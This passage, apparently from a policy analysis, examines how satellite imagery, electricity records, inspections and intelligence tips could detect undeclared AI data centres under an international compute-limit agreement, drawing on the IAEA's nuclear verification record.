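Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also be a paper mill, a smelter or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of a mid-size commercial customer, and the United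 States has millions of those.

The 10-megawatt boundary is less firm than it sounds. Amazon's standard data centres are far larger than this but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that the boundary comes from a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A boundary in megawatts also corresponds to more computing each year, because newer chips do more computing per watt. At a PUE of 1.2, a 10-megawatt facility has 8.3 megawatts for its IT equipment, enough for about 6,500 H100s. It would hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with the chips that Epoch AI assumes are in Google's third Omaha building, and about 42,000 with those it projects for the fifth building in 2028. If satellites get no better at finding small sites, the amount of computing they can miss will more than triple in two years.

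Whether this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of computing. Scher and colleagues (2025) set the lowest limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) set theirs at 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre (2025) both chose 10²⁷. The table shows what it would take to reach each limit with H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

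| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Facility power for those chips (megawatts) | Time that 10,000 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4.4 | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 440 | 8 years |

Breaking the highest limit in 100 days at one site would take a facility three times as powerful as a building at Stargate Abilene, and satellites are good at finding facilities of that size. The lowest limit could be broken at a site far too small to recognise in satellite images. A government that signed an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ would have to depend almost entirely on other evidence.

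### Joshua Clymer's classifier

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from *Data Center Classifier* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, which tested a classifier, a program that in this case sorts images of data centres from images of other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

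These results fit the argument about cooling equipment, but they don't show exactly where detection begins to fail. The classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between those two sizes, so the true boundary could be at 4 megawatts or at 9. Four misses also can't rule out a fairly high success rate, because a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

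The perfect score above 10 megawatts is just as hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites. If there were 20, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, and if there were 100, it would probably be at least 97 per cent. They also do not report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre, which would matter even more in a search of a whole country.

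### False alarms in a national search

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres from scratch in satellite images, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automatic detection as mostly conceptual for now. These doubts are compatible with Clymer's result, because recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than searching a country for one. Very few of a country's buildings are data centres, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many false alarms in total.

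Suppose a country has N buildings large enough to be worth checking, leaving out the declared data centres, and n of them are undeclared data centres. If a classifier flags a share h of the data centres and a share f of the ordinary buildings, then

share of flagged buildings that are data centres = (n × h) ÷ (n × h + (N − n) × f)

Suppose N is 1 million, n is 10, and the classifier finds all ten. The table shows the result for four assumed false alarm rates. The last column shows how long it would take to visit every flagged building at 2,900 inspections a year, which Baker gives as the recent workload of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites around the world.

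| False-alarm rate | Ordinary buildings flagged | Flagged buildings that are data centres | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 17 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 4 months |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 | 2 weeks |

Even if a classifier is right about 99 per cent of ordinary buildings, 999 of every 1,000 buildings it flags would be false alarms. Nobody would send inspectors to all of them, but an analyst could first look at a sharper image of each one. At ten minutes per image, checking 10,000 flagged buildings would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. False alarms would therefore make a search laborious but not hopeless, provided that the analyst can dismiss most of them from an image.

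A search for surface-to-air missile sites in China gives an idea of what is achievable. Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the sites and ran it on about 19.6 million image tiles covering a large area of the south-east. It flagged only about 9,300 tiles, or one in 2,100, before a further program grouped neighbouring detections. Its average accuracy in tests was 98.2 per cent, and wrongly flagging the other 1.8 per cent of tiles in the search would have produced some 350,000 false alarms.

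The same rate would flag about 470 of the million buildings in the example, but data centres would probably be harder to pick out. Most of those tiles presumably showed fields, forests and houses, which look nothing like a missile site, while many of the million buildings would be warehouses and factories, which can look like data centres.

Images for such a search would be expensive but affordable for a government. The Federation of American Scientists says commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million, close to the IAEA's verification budget of roughly $150 million in 2022. A search limited to built-up land would cost much less, and governments with their own satellites wouldn't have to buy every image.

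Governments would also need to know how much to trust a search that finds nothing. Suppose they initially see a 20 per cent chance that a country has one large undeclared data centre. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, an empty result would reduce their estimate to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 per cent

If the search had only a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the estimate would still be 11 per cent. The success rate should be measured on sites like the ones governments fear, but nobody has done this. Concealment and dispersal make sites harder to detect, so a rate measured on ordinary data centres will be too high. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

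### What images cannot settle

AI hardware researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whose estimates of the number of data centres appear above, made a more basic objection in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because the images reveal little about the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption. The Federation replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction and visible equipment independently, and to support broad estimates of capacity.

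Heim and Pilz are still right that images can't show the type of chip, and images also can't show what the chips are doing. Their point about power is weaker now that Epoch AI judges most of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

These limits matter less in a search for undeclared sites than in checking a reported training run. The searcher only has to find a building that deserves an inspection, and inspectors can then count the chips. The agreement could make this easier by requiring owners to declare every data centre above a certain size, not only those used for AI. Failing to declare one of these would then be a violation whatever was inside, so a country could not excuse it by saying that the building held ordinary servers.

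### Secret sites under nuclear inspections

Governments have tried to detect secret nuclear programmes for more than fifty years, and Baker's review of their methods suggests how a search for data centres might fail. The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites instead of inspections because the Soviet government feared espionage. That is a precedent for verification by satellite, but missile launchers are more distinctive than data centres, and each side knew roughly what to look for.

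The IAEA's inspections started from declarations instead. Under its standard agreements, which date from the early 1970s, a country reports its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and inspectors check those reports. This has worked very well at declared sites. Baker found no case in which a country had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under these inspections.

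Countries that wanted nuclear weapons built secret facilities instead of using declared ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did this while the standard agreements were in force, and inspectors did not find the sites. Iraq came close to making a weapon, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The outside world discovered the extent of its programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

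The inspections missed these sites because governments had not designed them to find secret facilities. According to the experts Baker cites, the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to do that, and thought few countries could build the whole chain of plants needed for a weapon. They also considered it politically impossible to let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated a stronger agreement called the Additional Protocol. It lets inspectors take samples almost anywhere in a country and requires governments to declare more kinds of places, such as workshops that make centrifuges. An undeclared centrifuge workshop is therefore suspicious even if it holds no nuclear material.

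No country is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while the protocol applied to it. Iran did carry out some undeclared nuclear work, but the IAEA detected it. Baker describes this record as encouraging but short. Establishing that nothing is hidden also takes a long time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 countries with both kinds of agreement.

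Inspectors looking for AI chips would lack one kind of evidence that nuclear inspectors have. At three suspect sites in Iran, samples contained particles of processed uranium, which were good evidence of past nuclear work that inspectors had not seen. Chips leave no comparable residue, so inspectors would have to reach the building while the chips were still inside, or find records of them.

Accounts can sometimes make up for this. In North Korea, early inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, so the IAEA knew something was missing before anyone had found all the sites. A large gap between a country's chip purchases and its declarations could raise similar suspicion.

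### Narrowing the search

Governments can reduce the number of false alarms by combining sources. In the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives 10 undeclared data centres among about 10,000 flagged buildings. If electricity records from utilities show that only 2 per cent of the wrongly flagged buildings have a large, steady load, 200 false alarms remain, and about one in 21 of the remaining buildings is an undeclared data centre. Inspectors working at the IAEA's pace could visit all 210 in under a month.

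The two per cent figure may be optimistic because Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity records as independent. A building that looks like a data centre in images may also resemble one in electricity records. A chip factory, for example, has both heavy cooling and a steady load. If 20 per cent of the false alarms passed the second test, 2,000 would remain. Utilities would also have to cooperate, and a government hiding a site could prevent that.

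An insider can help more than either by telling inspectors where to look. Suppose an employee reveals that one site is in a district with 1 per cent of the country's buildings. The classifier would wrongly flag about 100 buildings there, and electricity records would reduce them to two. Inspectors would then have three buildings to visit, including the real site, instead of 210.

The nuclear record suggests that tips would be at least as important as images. The IAEA has investigated secret facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it started mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. In Iraq, it acted after the war under special powers from the UN Security Council. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's routine methods had been the first to detect a secret facility.

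Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and point out that these methods have strong precedents. They would probably work best for large sites, because a smaller data centre has fewer employees who could report it, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. A smaller site also leaves fewer permits and sales records.

Inspectors need the authority to act on what they learn. The IAEA's standard agreements allow special inspections, but it has seldom used them because governments expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first. It did not carry out a special inspection in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there, and concluded only several years later that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Six of the eight AI proposals include challenge inspections, which would avoid this problem only if governments agreed to a low standard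 of evidence for them.

In 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that American intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign computing on their own. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The institute argues that even the best equipment for checking declared data centres is useful only if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared ones. It also warns that this equipment may not be ready when governments want an agreement, since by some estimates barely 50 people in the world are working on it. Agencies would then have to do much of the checking themselves.

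The institute wants them to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing and what they use it for. It suggests using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and accounts of the chip supply chain. It compares this to how American agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA.

Baker's findings support the recommendation, because intelligence agencies supplied the tips in three of the four nuclear cases. But relying on the agencies alone would repeat the assumption that failed in Iraq. Other governments might also reject an accusation from a rival's intelligence agency, particularly if the agency refused to explain how it knew. Baker suggests that this is why the IAEA investigates sites that an agency has already found, since the agency's own conclusions may lack the IAEA's international credibility. An agreement on AI would need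 a similar body with the right to enter suspected sites.
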